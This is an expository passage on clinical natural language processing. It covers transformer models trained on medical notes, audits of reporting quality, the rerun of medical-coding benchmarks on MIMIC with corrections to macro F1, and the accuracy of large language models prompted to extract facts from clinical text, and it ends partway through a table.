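BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so the computation required grows with the square of the length. A passage of 512 tokens needs about 262,000 comparisons per attention pattern, and one of 4,096 tokens needs 64 times as many.

The average discharge summary in the CAML experiment is well over this limit, and a patient's full record is far longer, so developers have to cut the text. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A large language model for electronic health records*, answered questions about long notes by sliding a window of 446 tokens over the text, with 50 tokens of overlap. A note of 2,000 tokens takes five windows. If the first window mentions an allergy and the last mentions a prescription for the same drug, the model never processes the two together. This matters little for marking drug names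 but is a problem for medical coding and for any question about a whole stay.

### Separating the network from the text

Si and colleagues trained several kinds of word representation on general text and on about 1.9 million notes from MIMIC-III. They used each to extract concepts in four public tasks, two from i2b2 and two from SemEval, another series of competitions. GloVe, one of these representations, gives each word a single fixed vector. The table shows F1 with exact matching, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four scores.

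| Representation | i2b2 2010 | i2b2 2012 | SemEval 2014 | SemEval 2015 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, general text | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.753 |
| GloVe, clinical notes | 0.851 | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.767 | 0.787 |
| ELMo, general text | 0.838 | 0.766 | 0.723 | 0.752 | 0.770 |
| ELMo, clinical notes | 0.878 | 0.805 | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.818 |
| Larger BERT, general text | 0.855 | 0.781 | 0.788 | 0.780 | 0.801 |
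| Larger BERT, clinical notes | 0.903 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.834 |

On average, replacing GloVe with BERT added a little under five points, whether or not the researchers trained the models on clinical text. Training on clinical text added a little over three points to both models. The gains varied widely between tasks. On i2b2 2010, general BERT scored 1.4 points higher than general GloVe, and training on clinical text added another 4.8. On SemEval 2014, general BERT scored about 8.5 points higher than general GloVe, and training on clinical text added two more.

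Among the models trained on clinical notes, switching from GloVe to ELMo produced about two thirds of the average gain from switching to BERT. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving a word different vectors in different sentences, which recurrent networks such as ELMo can also do. Zhu, Paschalidis and Tahmasebi (2018), in *Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Word Embedding*, had already trained ELMo on clinical reports and medical Wikipedia pages and scored 0.886 on i2b2 2010.

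The separation is imperfect. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters (learned weights), so its advantage over GloVe comes partly from its size. The clinical BERT started from the general one, so it learned from both kinds of text, whereas the clinical GloVe learned only from notes. For the smaller BERT, the reported 2010 score is the highest among versions saved every 20,000 training steps, which probably makes clinical training look slightly better than it was.

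Si and colleagues used the full 2010 collection, so their 0.903 is comparable with the LSTM's 0.858 and the competition winner's 0.852. The gain over the LSTM was much larger than the earlier gain from replacing hand-built features with recurrent networks. On the two SemEval tasks, however, the best earlier systems, from 2014 and 2015, had scored 0.803 and 0.813, and clinical BERT scored less than half a point higher on each.

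### The public ClinicalBERT models

Si and colleagues did not release their models. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, trained BERT on about two million MIMIC-III notes and released the resulting models, which became a standard baseline. Some versions started from BioBERT, a BERT model that another team had trained on biomedical research articles. The ClinicalBERT whose attention patterns were discussed earlier is a different model, also from 2019. The table gives accuracy for MedNLI and exact-match F1 for the other tasks. In MedNLI, a model decides whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note, contradicts it or does neither.

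| Task | BERT | BioBERT (articles) | BERT + notes | BioBERT + notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 0.776 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.827 |
| i2b2 2010, concepts | 0.835 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.872 |
| i2b2 2012, concepts | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.785 | 0.789 |
| i2b2 2006, de-identification | 0.939 | 0.948 | 0.915 | 0.947 |
| i2b2 2014, de-identification | 0.928 | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.925 |

On the first three tasks, training on articles alone helped about as much as training on notes alone. Adding notes to a model already trained on articles raised scores by zero to two points. Much of the apparent gain from clinical text may therefore come from training on medical text of any kind.

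Training on clinical notes did not improve de-identification, and on the 2006 task it lowered plain BERT's score by more than two points. MIMIC replaces names with placeholders, whereas the de-identification tasks use realistic invented names, so the model had trained on sentences of a different form. Alsentzer and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure took 17 to 18 days on one graphics processor. They released the models partly because many hospital groups could not spare that much computing time.

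### GatorTron

Yang and colleagues tested how much training on more notes and using larger models could raise the scores. They trained their GatorTron models on more than 90 billion words, including over 82 billion from 290 million notes at University of Florida Health, whereas ClinicalBERT had trained on 0.5 billion words of notes. The largest GatorTron has 8.9 billion parameters and took about six days to train on 992 graphics processors. In the table, the base model has 345 million parameters, and the question-answering rows show the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

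| Task | ClinicalBERT | Base, quarter of the text | Base, all text | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2010, concepts | 0.878 | 0.886 | 0.889 | 0.900 |
| i2b2 2012, concepts | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.792 | 0.809 |
| MedNLI | 0.827 | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.902 |
| Questions about medication | 0.241 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.316 |
| Questions about relations | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.903 | 0.931 |

Training the base model on four times as much text raised its score by 0.3 points on three of the five rows. Making the model 26 times larger added one to two points on concept extraction and 3.5 on MedNLI. Yang and colleagues conclude that size helps most on complex tasks. Some of the improvement in concept extraction came from marking longer phrases. For example, GatorTron marked "a mildly dilated ascending aorta" as a problem, where ClinicalBERT marked only "mildly dilated".

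Yang and colleagues' score of 0.900 on i2b2 2010 is no higher than the one Si and colleagues reported three years earlier with a far smaller model. However, Si and colleagues had the full collection, while Yang and colleagues probably had the smaller one that is still available.

### Matched pairs of models

Lehman and colleagues (2023) made the best-controlled comparison, in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* They took transformers of the same design and size, some trained on general text and some on medical text, and fine-tuned them on three tasks: MedNLI; RadQA, in which a model finds the answer to a doctor's question in a radiology report; and CLIP, in which it finds the sentences of a discharge summary that call for follow-up. T5 is a transformer that takes in text and generates text.

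| Model | Parameters | MedNLI, accuracy | RadQA, F1 | CLIP, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, general | 220 million | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.594 |
| T5-Base, clinical | 220 million | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.652 |
| T5-Large, general | 770 million | 0.849 | 0.700 | 0.629 |
| T5-Large, clinical | 770 million | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| T5-XL, general | 3 billion | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.640 |
| RoBERTa, general | 345 million | 0.852 | 0.684 | 0.677 |
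| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.707 |

Clinical training raised T5's scores by two to six points when the model design was kept the same. The clinical T5-Large also scored slightly higher than a general model about four times its size. BioClinRoBERTa scored up to 7.5 points higher than RoBERTa, but it was trained mostly on research articles and only a small share of clinical notes, so the gain reflects both kinds of text.

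Training on biomedical articles alone was less useful for clinical text. PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on such articles, scored ten points higher than GatorTron on US medical licensing questions but lower on MedNLI and RadQA. Exam questions use complete, edited sentences, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can handle the abbreviations and fragments in clinical notes.

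BioClinRoBERTa scored 0.900 on MedNLI, almost the same as the largest GatorTron, which scored 0.902 with 26 times as many parameters. The base GatorTron scored 0.883 in this study and 0.867 when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it. The same model's score on the same task can therefore differ by 1.6 points depending on who fine-tunes it, and many of the gaps in these tables are no larger.

All three tasks use text from MIMIC, and so did the pre-training of every clinical model in the comparison. The advantage might be smaller at a hospital whose notes none of the models had seen. None of the tasks tests long documents either. On RadQA and CLIP, the advantage of clinical models was largest when the researchers used only 5% or 10% of the labelled examples, which is closer to the position of most hospitals. (They also found that prompted models such as GPT-3 did worse than fine-tuned ones.)

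A hospital also has to consider the cost of computing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. Pre-training the clinical T5-Large takes a lot of computation, but the model then needs less computation per note than the larger T5-XL. Lehman and colleagues estimated that the savings would offset the pre-training after about 40 billion tokens, or roughly two and a half years of notes at University of Florida Health. Using the model for several tasks would shorten that time.

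Models trained on clinical text do not always outperform general ones. *A Survey of Spanish Clinical Language Models* (2023) compared the most promising Spanish clinical models on a range of text collections, and none beat a large general multilingual model. This was true even of clinical models adapted from the best open model.

### Longer inputs in 2025

By 2022, clinical versions of Longformer and BigBird had raised the input limit to 4,096 tokens. These transformers save computation by comparing each token with only some of the others. ModernBERT, a redesigned general model, accepts 8,192 tokens, which is enough for most single notes. Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025), in *Clinical ModernBERT*, trained ModernBERT on research abstracts, MIMIC-IV notes and medical codes paired with their descriptions. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, point out that this training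 used sequences of only 128 tokens, which may limit what the model learned about distant parts of a note.

Sounack and colleagues trained their own version on full-length inputs, using 50.7 billion tokens of research literature and 2.8 billion from 20 clinical data sets. They report that it outperformed earlier medical models of this type on four tasks. Some of the data sets contain realistic invented names instead of blanks, which addresses the de-identification problem that Alsentzer and colleagues found.

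About 98% of the clinical text is from MIMIC by Sounack and colleagues' own token counts, although they present the use of 20 data sets from several countries as a remedy for dependence on a single hospital. Most of their test sets contain short texts, such as abstracts, single sentences and social history sections, so they provide little evidence about the benefit of longer inputs.

### What hospitals and their researchers used

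In a later count by Klug and colleagues, transformers overtook recurrent networks in deep learning research after 2019. But much of the work on hospitals' own text still relied on rules and dictionaries. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses* (Bazoge, Morin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 194 papers from 2002 to 2021 on text from clinical data warehouses, the databases in which hospitals combine records for research. Symbolic methods (rules, patterns and dictionaries) made up 53.4% of the methods, other machine learning 30.2% and deep learning 16.4%.

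These are shares of 232 uses of a method, since a paper could use several. They also cover two decades. Adding up the review's counts by period gives a clearer picture:

| Period | Symbolic | Machine learning | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2015 | 48 (74%) | 17 (26%) | 0 |
| 2016–2021 | 76 (46%) | 53 (32%) | 38 (23%) |

The share of symbolic methods fell sharply, but their number rose. Some of the deep learning methods used word2vec with older networks, so transformers account for only part of the 23%. The review ends three years after BERT appeared and will have missed papers that did not call their source a data warehouse.

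*A survey on clinical natural language processing in the United Kingdom* reports a different mix of methods in its 107 papers from 2007 to 2022, with 48.1% using conventional machine learning, 18.9% rules and 16.0% deep learning. Its reviewers counted only the main or best method in each paper, which leaves out rules used in support of another method. More than half of the papers worked on research literature, and only 29% used health records. Even so, both the number and share of papers using rules began to rise again in 2018.

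Rules persist partly because many hospital questions are narrow. Researchers in the data warehouse papers wanted a bone density value, a smoking status or a category that radiologists write in a standard form, and a pattern can often find these. Bazoge and colleagues put the F1 of rules for negation and similar context at about 0.90, which leaves limited room for a more demanding method to improve on them. Ready-made tools such as cTAKES also work without annotated notes, whereas even a pre-trained transformer needs some for fine-tuning.

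Hospitals also have trouble running and sharing transformers. The UK reviewers found that many secure environments for patient data lack the necessary software libraries or computing power. A model trained on notes may reproduce private details from them, so its owners may be unable to share it. The reviewers knew of no shareable large language model trained on British records.

Only six of the 107 UK studies led to software in use in the National Health Service. All six tools link phrases to concepts in large medical vocabularies, so one installation can serve many departments.

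## Audits of reporting and reruns of published models, 2020 to 2023

From 2020, several reviews checked whether papers reported whose notes the developers used, who labelled them, and whether the test notes were new to the software. Hospitals need this information to choose among these systems. In 2023, one team retrained the leading medical coding models and found faults in how earlier researchers had divided the data, configured the models and calculated the scores.

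### Fifteen criteria for radiology studies

Davidson, Poon and colleagues (2021), in *The reporting quality of natural language processing studies*, audited research on radiology reports, which are short, fairly easy to obtain and written in a limited vocabulary. They searched Google Scholar in November 2019, screened 4,836 records and kept 164 studies dated from January 2015 to October 2019.

No reporting guideline for clinical NLP existed at the time, so Davidson and colleagues drew up 15 criteria based on guidance for epidemiology and machine learning. The table shows how many studies met each one. Percentages are out of all 164 studies unless the table gives a different denominator.

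| Group | Criterion | Studies meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | How the researchers sampled the reports | 43.3% |
| | Whether the scans came from comparable machines | 6.7% |
| Data sets | A data set of more than 200 | 85.4% |
| | Size of the training set | 63.4% |
| | Size of the test set | 67.7% |
| | Size of the validation set | 45.7% |
| Reference standard | Size of the annotated set | 67.1% |
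| | Annotation by a radiologist or other specialist | 42.7% |
| | Number of annotators | 55.5% |
| | Agreement between annotators | 60.9% of 110 |
| Outcomes | Precision | 48.8% |
| | Recall | 53.7% |
| Reproducibility | External validation | 10.8% of 139 |
| | Data available to others | 8.5% |
| | Code available to others | 9.1% |

The median study met five criteria. The mean, calculated from the percentages, is about 6.5, which suggests that a minority of studies reported much more than the rest.

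These reporting gaps make it hard to judge bias. Only 71 studies explained how they sampled their reports, and 33 of those used consecutive ones. If a team instead picks reports that are easy to classify, its score will overstate how well the model performs in everyday use, and readers can't detect this if the paper doesn't describe the sampling.

Some criteria are less informative than others. One concerns the imaging machine, but a team that receives only the text may not know which machine produced the scans. Another, a data set of more than 200, measures a study's design rather than its reporting, and 93.3% of the studies did state their size. The term "validation set" is ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues meant a separate set for testing the software in a clinical setting, whereas machine learning researchers usually mean the notes on which they tune a model.

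Even a yes-or-no item can be hard to count. The audit lists 15 of the 164 studies as having external validation, but *A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports* (Casey, Davidson and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper by the same team on the same studies, lists ten. By either count, roughly nine in ten studies did not test their software on another institution's reports.

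Reporting of data splits improved. The share of studies that gave the size of their training set rose from 45.5% in 2015 to 74.5% in 2019. The share rose from 40.9% to 78.2% for test sets and from 31.8% to 56.4% for validation sets. Part of this rise may come from a change in methods, since a rule-based system may have no training set to report. Davidson and colleagues saw no clear improvement across the criteria as a whole.

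Casey and colleagues also found no link between the quality of reporting and the scores. They plotted precision, recall and F1 separately for studies that met more than five criteria and those that met five or fewer. This was a weak test because the studies had different tasks and data, and those that gave none of the three scores could not appear in the plots. Casey and colleagues note that 17% of the studies had an F1 above 0.85, but that these scores are hard to compare because most of the studies used different data sets. The lack of a pattern therefore doesn't show that scores from careless studies are as reliable as those from careful ones.

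The audit also provides little evidence about deep learning in particular, because only 16 of the 164 studies used deep learning alone, 14 of them from 2019. Another 26% used only rules, and 24% used only conventional machine learning. Poor reporting was common in clinical NLP before neural networks dominated it.

### Claims that a system will work elsewhere

*Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts*, by Kersloot and colleagues, examined how researchers tested their software in the 77 studies it reviewed. In 22 studies (29%), the researchers either did not test it on unseen data or did not describe such a test.

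This is less concerning for the 12 of the 22 studies that, according to the review's tables, ran an existing system, such as a dictionary tool, which may have needed no training on the researchers' notes. The other ten built or adapted software, so their scores may come from the same notes that guided the design.

The reviewers also found a claim that the method would generalise in 23 papers, only five of which supported it with external validation. One team worked on Spanish documents and expected its method to be easily portable to other languages, and another made a similar claim after working only on Korean discharge summaries, but neither tested its claim.

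Of these 77 studies, 86% reported precision, compared with 48.8% of those in the radiology audit. The difference is probably mainly because Kersloot and colleagues excluded papers that did not evaluate their software, while Davidson and colleagues accepted any study with some NLP results. Even with the stricter selection, the 77 studies used 20 different performance measures. Twenty-four compared their system with an existing one, but only four tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

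General guidelines for medical research already existed, including TRIPOD for prediction models and STARD for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Kersloot and colleagues suggest that NLP researchers often ignored them because they include items that do not apply to text processing and omit others that matter for it. They proposed 16 recommendations for NLP studies, such as publishing the source code and stating which version of a medical vocabulary the software uses.

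### Small training sets from few hospitals

The review by Spasic and Nenadic examined the text used to train models in 110 studies. Most studies used hundreds or thousands of documents, and some used as few as 40. Only ten used tens of thousands, and a handful used more.

Hospitals often had far more text than the researchers used. One team took 2,159 reports from a collection of 24 million, less than 0.01%. Gehrmann and colleagues labelled 1,610 of 52,746 discharge summaries. Spasic and Nenadic attribute this to the cost of annotation. Most of the largest training sets came from studies that could take labels, such as whether a patient died in hospital or returned after discharge, from the coded record.

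Few studies drew on several hospitals. Nine used data from two institutions, three used data from three institutions, and four used data from between five and 28 institutions each. Another nine used records from the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs more than 1,200 health care facilities and gives researchers central access to their notes.

The review does not report how much accuracy models lose at a second institution. In Zitu and colleagues' experiment, a model trained in Ohio scored nine F1 points lower on the Boston notes than the best model trained in Boston. Its shortfall from a perfect score was therefore about two thirds larger, although the two models were not the same. A similar loss would make many of the good scores in these reviews mediocre, and readers usually cannot tell which ones.

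Even these results leave out the worst-reported quarter of the papers that passed screening, which Spasic and Nenadic dropped for that reason.

### The medical coding models, retrained

Audits of this kind can show that a paper omits its settings, but someone has to rerun the models to find out whether the omission matters. Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) did this for medical coding in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*. Comparison should have been easy in this field, because most researchers used the same public notes. They retrained well-known models under identical conditions, including CAML, the network with separate attention weights for each code. They found that several models had underperformed because of weak settings, that the split between training and test sets was poor, and that earlier researchers had calculated macro F1 badly.

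The usual split of MIMIC-III, which dates from the CAML experiment of 2018, puts about 6% of the discharge summaries in the test set. Many codes are rare, and a random split can easily leave a rare code out of the test set. If a code occurs in ten stays and each stay has a 6.4% chance of being in the test set, the code has a 0.936¹⁰, or about 52%, chance of being absent from it. More than half of the codes in this version of MIMIC-III never occur in the test set, so the test set cannot be used to measure how well a model assigns them.

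Edin and colleagues split the data again using stratified sampling, which keeps each code's share of the stays roughly equal in the training and test sets. They also left out the rarest codes. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* (2024) reports 3,681 codes in the cleaned MIMIC-III, down from 8,922 in the original.

The weak settings included choices that engineers make before training, such as how fast the network learns. Another setting is the cut-off, the probability above which the software assigns a code. Suppose a network gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.35 to a patient's three correct codes and 0.36 to a wrong one. With the conventional cut-off of 0.5, it assigns only the first code, so precision is 1, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.33, it assigns all four, so precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and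 F1 is 0.86.

Tuning the cut-off does not change the network. A team that tunes it for its own model but not for the older ones will therefore report an improvement unrelated to the model's design. Edin and colleagues tuned the cut-off for every model.

### A macro F1 that no system could raise to 1

The fault in macro F1 follows from the missing codes. Take a collection with four codes, two of which never occur in the test set:

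| Code | True cases in the test set | System's F1 | F1 in the older calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 200 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sarcoidosis | 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Plague | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Leprosy | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.60 | 0.30 |

No one in the test has plague or leprosy, and the system correctly assigns neither code. F1 for each code is therefore zero divided by zero, which the older calculation recorded as 0. Under that calculation, even a perfect system would have a macro F1 of only 0.50 on this test. Averaging over just the two codes that occur gives this system a macro F1 of 0.60.

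In the real data, Edin and colleagues' correction roughly doubled macro F1. This account also fits the CAML experiment, where Mullenbach and colleagues calculated a macro F1 of 0.052 for a system that was perfect on only the 500 most common codes. That is close to 500 divided by 8,922, the total number of codes, including those absent from the test set.

CAML's published macro F1 of 0.088 therefore understated its performance on rare codes by about half. It still did poorly on them, and Edin and colleagues' error analysis confirmed that every model they tested did too. Micro F1 was unaffected because a code with no true cases and no false positives adds nothing to the pooled counts.

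Macro scores remain hard to compare across papers. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023), a separate benchmark, tested some of the same models as Edin and colleagues on MIMIC-IV, including LAAT, a recurrent network with attention for each code. HyperAI's web page of benchmark results, *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 10 1*, lists that benchmark's scores for LAAT as 0.554 micro F1 and 0.045 macro F1. Edin and colleagues reported 0.579 and 0.203 for LAAT on MIMIC-IV with ICD-10 codes. The micro scores are close, but Edin and colleagues' macro score is more than four times as high. The macro gap probably reflects differences in the code sets, the data splits and the handling of absent codes, not in the quality of LAAT.

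### The corrected ranking

The next table compares the micro F1 scores first published on MIMIC-III with Edin and colleagues' results on the MIMIC-IV stays with ICD-10 codes. The earlier scores for LAAT and MultiResCNN come from OpenCodePapers' *medical code prediction on mimic iii*, and the rerun scores come from HyperAI.

| Model | Design | Published, MIMIC-III | Rerun, MIMIC-IV | Rerun, macro F1 |
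|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | Pre-trained transformer, attention for each code | – | 0.585 | 0.211 |
| LAAT | Recurrent network, attention for each code | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.203 |
| MultiResCNN | Convolutional network with several filter widths | 0.552 | 0.569 | 0.211 |
| Bi-GRU | Recurrent network without attention | 0.417 | 0.501 | 0.106 |

CAML came fourth in the rerun, between MultiResCNN and the Bi-GRU. The older models kept the same order, but the gaps between their scores changed. LAAT's lead over the Bi-GRU was 15.8 points in the published scores and 7.8 in the rerun. MIMIC-IV is a larger collection with different codes, so the change of data may explain some of the difference. Another likely cause is weak settings for the older baseline, which would have exaggerated the benefit of later designs.

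PLM-ICD, a pre-trained transformer, also scored highest on the stays with older ICD-9 codes, but it led MultiResCNN, a good convolutional network, by only about two points. HyperAI's *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 9* lists micro F1 scores of 0.626 for PLM-ICD, 0.604 for MultiResCNN and 0.555 for the Bi-GRU.

Edin and colleagues also tested the common explanation that long notes cause errors in medical coding, and found that length had a negligible effect on performance. Rare codes were a much greater obstacle, so models that accept longer inputs may not improve coding by much.

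Edin and colleagues released their code and trained models. *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) used the code, but PLM-ICD performed notably worse than earlier papers had reported. The 2024 team noted that PLM-ICD was known to be unstable in training, with results that depend on the random starting values. They chose not to search for a favourable starting value and left the model out of their results. A single published score for the top-ranked model may therefore reflect a lucky run, and readers need the spread over several runs to judge a lead of one or two points.

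*Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) still uses the new training and test sets from Edin and colleagues, but it keeps all 8,929 codes in its version of MIMIC-III. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those of a paper that uses the version with 3,681 codes, even when both cite the same source for their data split.

### Codes missing from the reference standard

Even when the data are divided fairly and the formula is correct, the codes themselves may be wrong. MIMIC is the most popular data source for medical coding research, according to *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (2022). Its reference standard is the set of codes that the Boston hospital assigned at the time, which nobody had checked a second time. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, estimated that two people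 would need about 115 weeks and $316,000 to recode all the stays, so they used software to look for omissions.

Searle and colleagues began with the list of discharge diagnoses, which they found in 92% of the summaries. A typical list contains entries such as "HTN, DM, Osteoarthritis", where HTN is hypertension and DM is diabetes. They used MedCAT, a tool that combines a dictionary with a small neural network, to search these lists for diagnoses matching the 400 most common codes. They then compared the results with the codes the hospital had assigned.

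When MedCAT found a diagnosis without a matching code, the hospital might have missed it or MedCAT might have been wrong. A qualified clinical coder and a doctoral student checked 1,580 of these findings, up to ten for each code, and judged 87.9% of them correct. Their agreement was good (kappa 0.8). The researchers discarded the codes that failed this check.

For the ten most common codes, the share of possible omissions ranged from 0 to 35%. For unspecified hypertension, the most common code, it was 16%, or 3,312 cases. Longer lists of diagnoses tended to have more omissions, with a correlation of 0.50. This fits with coders having limited time for each patient and more to overlook in a complicated stay.

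When the reference standard is missing codes, a system can lose marks for correct findings. Suppose the hospital assigned a hypertension code to 100 patients and missed another 16 who had the disease. A perfect system would find all 116, but scoring against the hospital's codes would count 16 of them as false alarms, giving a precision of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.93. A system that had learned to repeat the hospital's omissions could score higher.

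The figures are estimates with errors in both directions. About one in eight of the checked findings was wrong. Some of the others may not be real omissions, because a more specific code may appear elsewhere in the record. Searle and colleagues suspect this for sepsis, which the diagnosis list may name only in general terms. It could also apply to hypertension, because ICD-9 has a combined code for hypertension with chronic kidney disease. MedCAT searched only the diagnosis lists, so it could not find omissions that were apparent only from the rest of the summary. Its findings matched only about 16% of the codes the hospital had assigned, even among the 182 codes it matched at least once. The study therefore shows that omissions are common for some frequent diagnoses, but it gives no reliable error rate for the whole collection.

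Kim and Ganapathi (2021), in *Read, Attend, and Code*, had human coders work on a sample of the MIMIC test set and reported that their network outperformed the coders. The hospital's own codes were the scoring standard, so a human coder who added a correct code that the hospital had left out scored lower. The network had learned from thousands of stays coded by the same hospital, including its omissions, and the human coders had not. The result shows that the network was better at reproducing the hospital's codes, but does not show that it coded patients more accurately.

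### Withheld data and withheld code

Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why researchers in this field rarely share data and code: patient privacy, inconsistent decisions by regulators, worries about cybersecurity, and concern about liability if others treat the software as a medical device. Developers may also lack the time to help other people use their systems. The reviewers compiled this list themselves, partly from a wider debate about medical AI, rather than by asking the 164 research teams.

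Privacy is a strong reason to withhold clinical notes, since a rare combination of events can identify a patient even without a name. It can also be a reason to withhold models trained on those notes.

Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding code than for withholding data. A program that splits notes into sentences, trains a network and calculates F1 normally contains no patient information. Some code does, such as rules containing text from real notes, but the developers can usually remove that text before publication.

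The counts also suggest that privacy is not the main obstacle. If it were, researchers would share code far more often than data. In the radiology audit, 15 studies shared code and 14 shared data. Kersloot and colleagues found a somewhat higher rate. Leaving out 20 studies that only used existing software, 15 of the remaining 57 (26%) published their code. (The review's text gives 57 as the number that did not publish it, but its table suggests that this is the number that had code to publish.)

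Some teams have shared almost everything except the notes. The repository *computer assisted ICD coding paper*, which accompanies a 2024 article based on MIMIC-III, contains no patient records, but it includes the code and the ID numbers of the hospital stays in each part of the data, so anyone with access to MIMIC can rebuild the same training and test sets. Searle and colleagues also published their scripts. They could not release their MedCAT model because of the licence on the medical thesaurus it relies on, but said others could train one in about a week on ordinary processors.

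Code is useful to outsiders even when the notes are private, whereas stay numbers are not. Another hospital can run the code on its own notes and so carry out the external validation that most of these studies lack. Readers can also use it to check the cut-off, the handling of absent codes and other details that rarely fit into a paper.

Open data without code has not been enough to reproduce published results. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, requires researchers to share their analysis code, but *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) reports that researchers with full access to the data have had difficulty reproducing published results exactly. It attributes this to unclear data preparation, inconsistent rules for selecting patients and differences in computing environments. Research teams could document all three without disclosing patient information.

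## The accuracy of large language models on clinical text, 2023 to 2026

Fine-tuning a transformer requires labelled notes, which few hospitals have the staff to produce. A large language model (LLM) can attempt the same task from a written instruction. Researchers tested this approach on clinical text much more often from 2023, and in October 2025 a meta-analysis pooled some of the results.

### An instruction in place of training

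An LLM writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, so the probability of a whole answer a is

p(a | instruction, note) = Πₜ p(aₜ | instruction, note, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Unlike fine-tuning, prompting leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the instruction.

Suppose a hospital wants to know which drugs the patient in the invented progress note is taking. A zero-shot prompt consists of an instruction and the note, with no solved examples:

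> List every drug the note names. For each one, give the name as written and its status: active, stopped or unknown. Answer only with a JSON array.

JSON is a plain-text format that other programs can read. The right answer has two entries:

`[{"drug": "ceftriaxone", "status": "stopped"}, {"drug": "metoprlol", "status": "active"}]`

A few-shot prompt includes solved examples, which can clarify what the instruction leaves unclear, such as whether "abx", short for antibiotics, counts as a drug name. In *BRIDGE*, a benchmark of 87 clinical tasks in nine languages, adding five randomly chosen examples raised the average scores of 91 of the 95 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5 out of 100. Asking models to reason step by step before answering helped only 11 of them, and only slightly.

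The model may also answer in a form that the hospital's software can't read. For example, when filling in the status of ceftriaxone, it might give "discontinued" a probability of 0.50, "stopped" 0.30, "active" 0.15 and "unknown" 0.05. (For simplicity, each word is one token.) Without constraints, it will probably write "discontinued", which is not on the list of allowed answers. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest, so "stopped" rises to 0.60, "active" to 0.30 and "unknown" to 0.10. This makes the answer readable, but it can still be wrong. If the pasted plan had led the model to give the highest probability to "active", the constraint would not have helped.

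Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, tested whether forcing models to answer in a fixed format improved their accuracy. It changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 for the seven models that did not write out their reasoning first, so most of the errors were in the content of the answers rather than their format.

Format can matter more for weaker models. In *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 small open models to find six symptoms in 1,000 short complaints from clinics in Wuhan, and counted any unreadable answer as "no symptoms". With the plainest prompt, both versions of Llama2-Chinese had an F1 of 0.00, the same as a system that never reports a symptom, though formatting may explain some of that failure. No single style of prompt suited all the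 models. The best result, an F1 of 0.89, came from Qwen3-8b with the plainest prompt. Adding a role to that prompt lowered its score to 0.78 but raised that of the smaller Qwen3-1.7b from 0.63 to 0.85.

Writing a good prompt can resemble writing the rules for a rule-based system. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, studied notes from a Stanford clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of diseases that scar or inflame the lungs. Their first prompt simply asked whether the note says that the patient has the disease, but the final version had a long list of conditions. For example, the model should answer yes if the patient takes nintedanib, a drug for lung scarring, and no if the patient has only widened airways. A physician checked GPT-4o's errors on ten notes, revised each prompt, and repeated this three to five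 times until the model made no errors. Developers of rule-based systems worked in much the same way, although the Stanford physician could write in English and needed far fewer notes.

Such rules also have the same weaknesses as older ones. The Stanford prompt instructs the model to rely on the assessment and plan when sections of a note disagree. In the invented note, that section was pasted from the day before, so a model following the prompt would report ceftriaxone as active.

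### Twenty-eight studies of radiology reports

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information*, pooled studies of software that extracts facts from free-text radiology reports. They searched six databases between 21 and 23 November 2024 and kept 28 studies that reported enough data to calculate the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. The studies covered 51,187 reports and 421,692 extracted items.

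The pooled sensitivity, or recall, was 91% (95% confidence interval 87 to 93%). The pooled specificity, the share of negative cases that the software leaves unflagged, was 96% (93 to 97%).

How useful such a system would be depends heavily on how common the finding is. The share of alarms that are right, which is the system's precision, is

sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

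Here is what the pooled figures imply for 1,000 reports, with one yes-or-no decision per report:

| | Finding in 1% of reports | Finding in 20% of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the finding | 10 | 200 |
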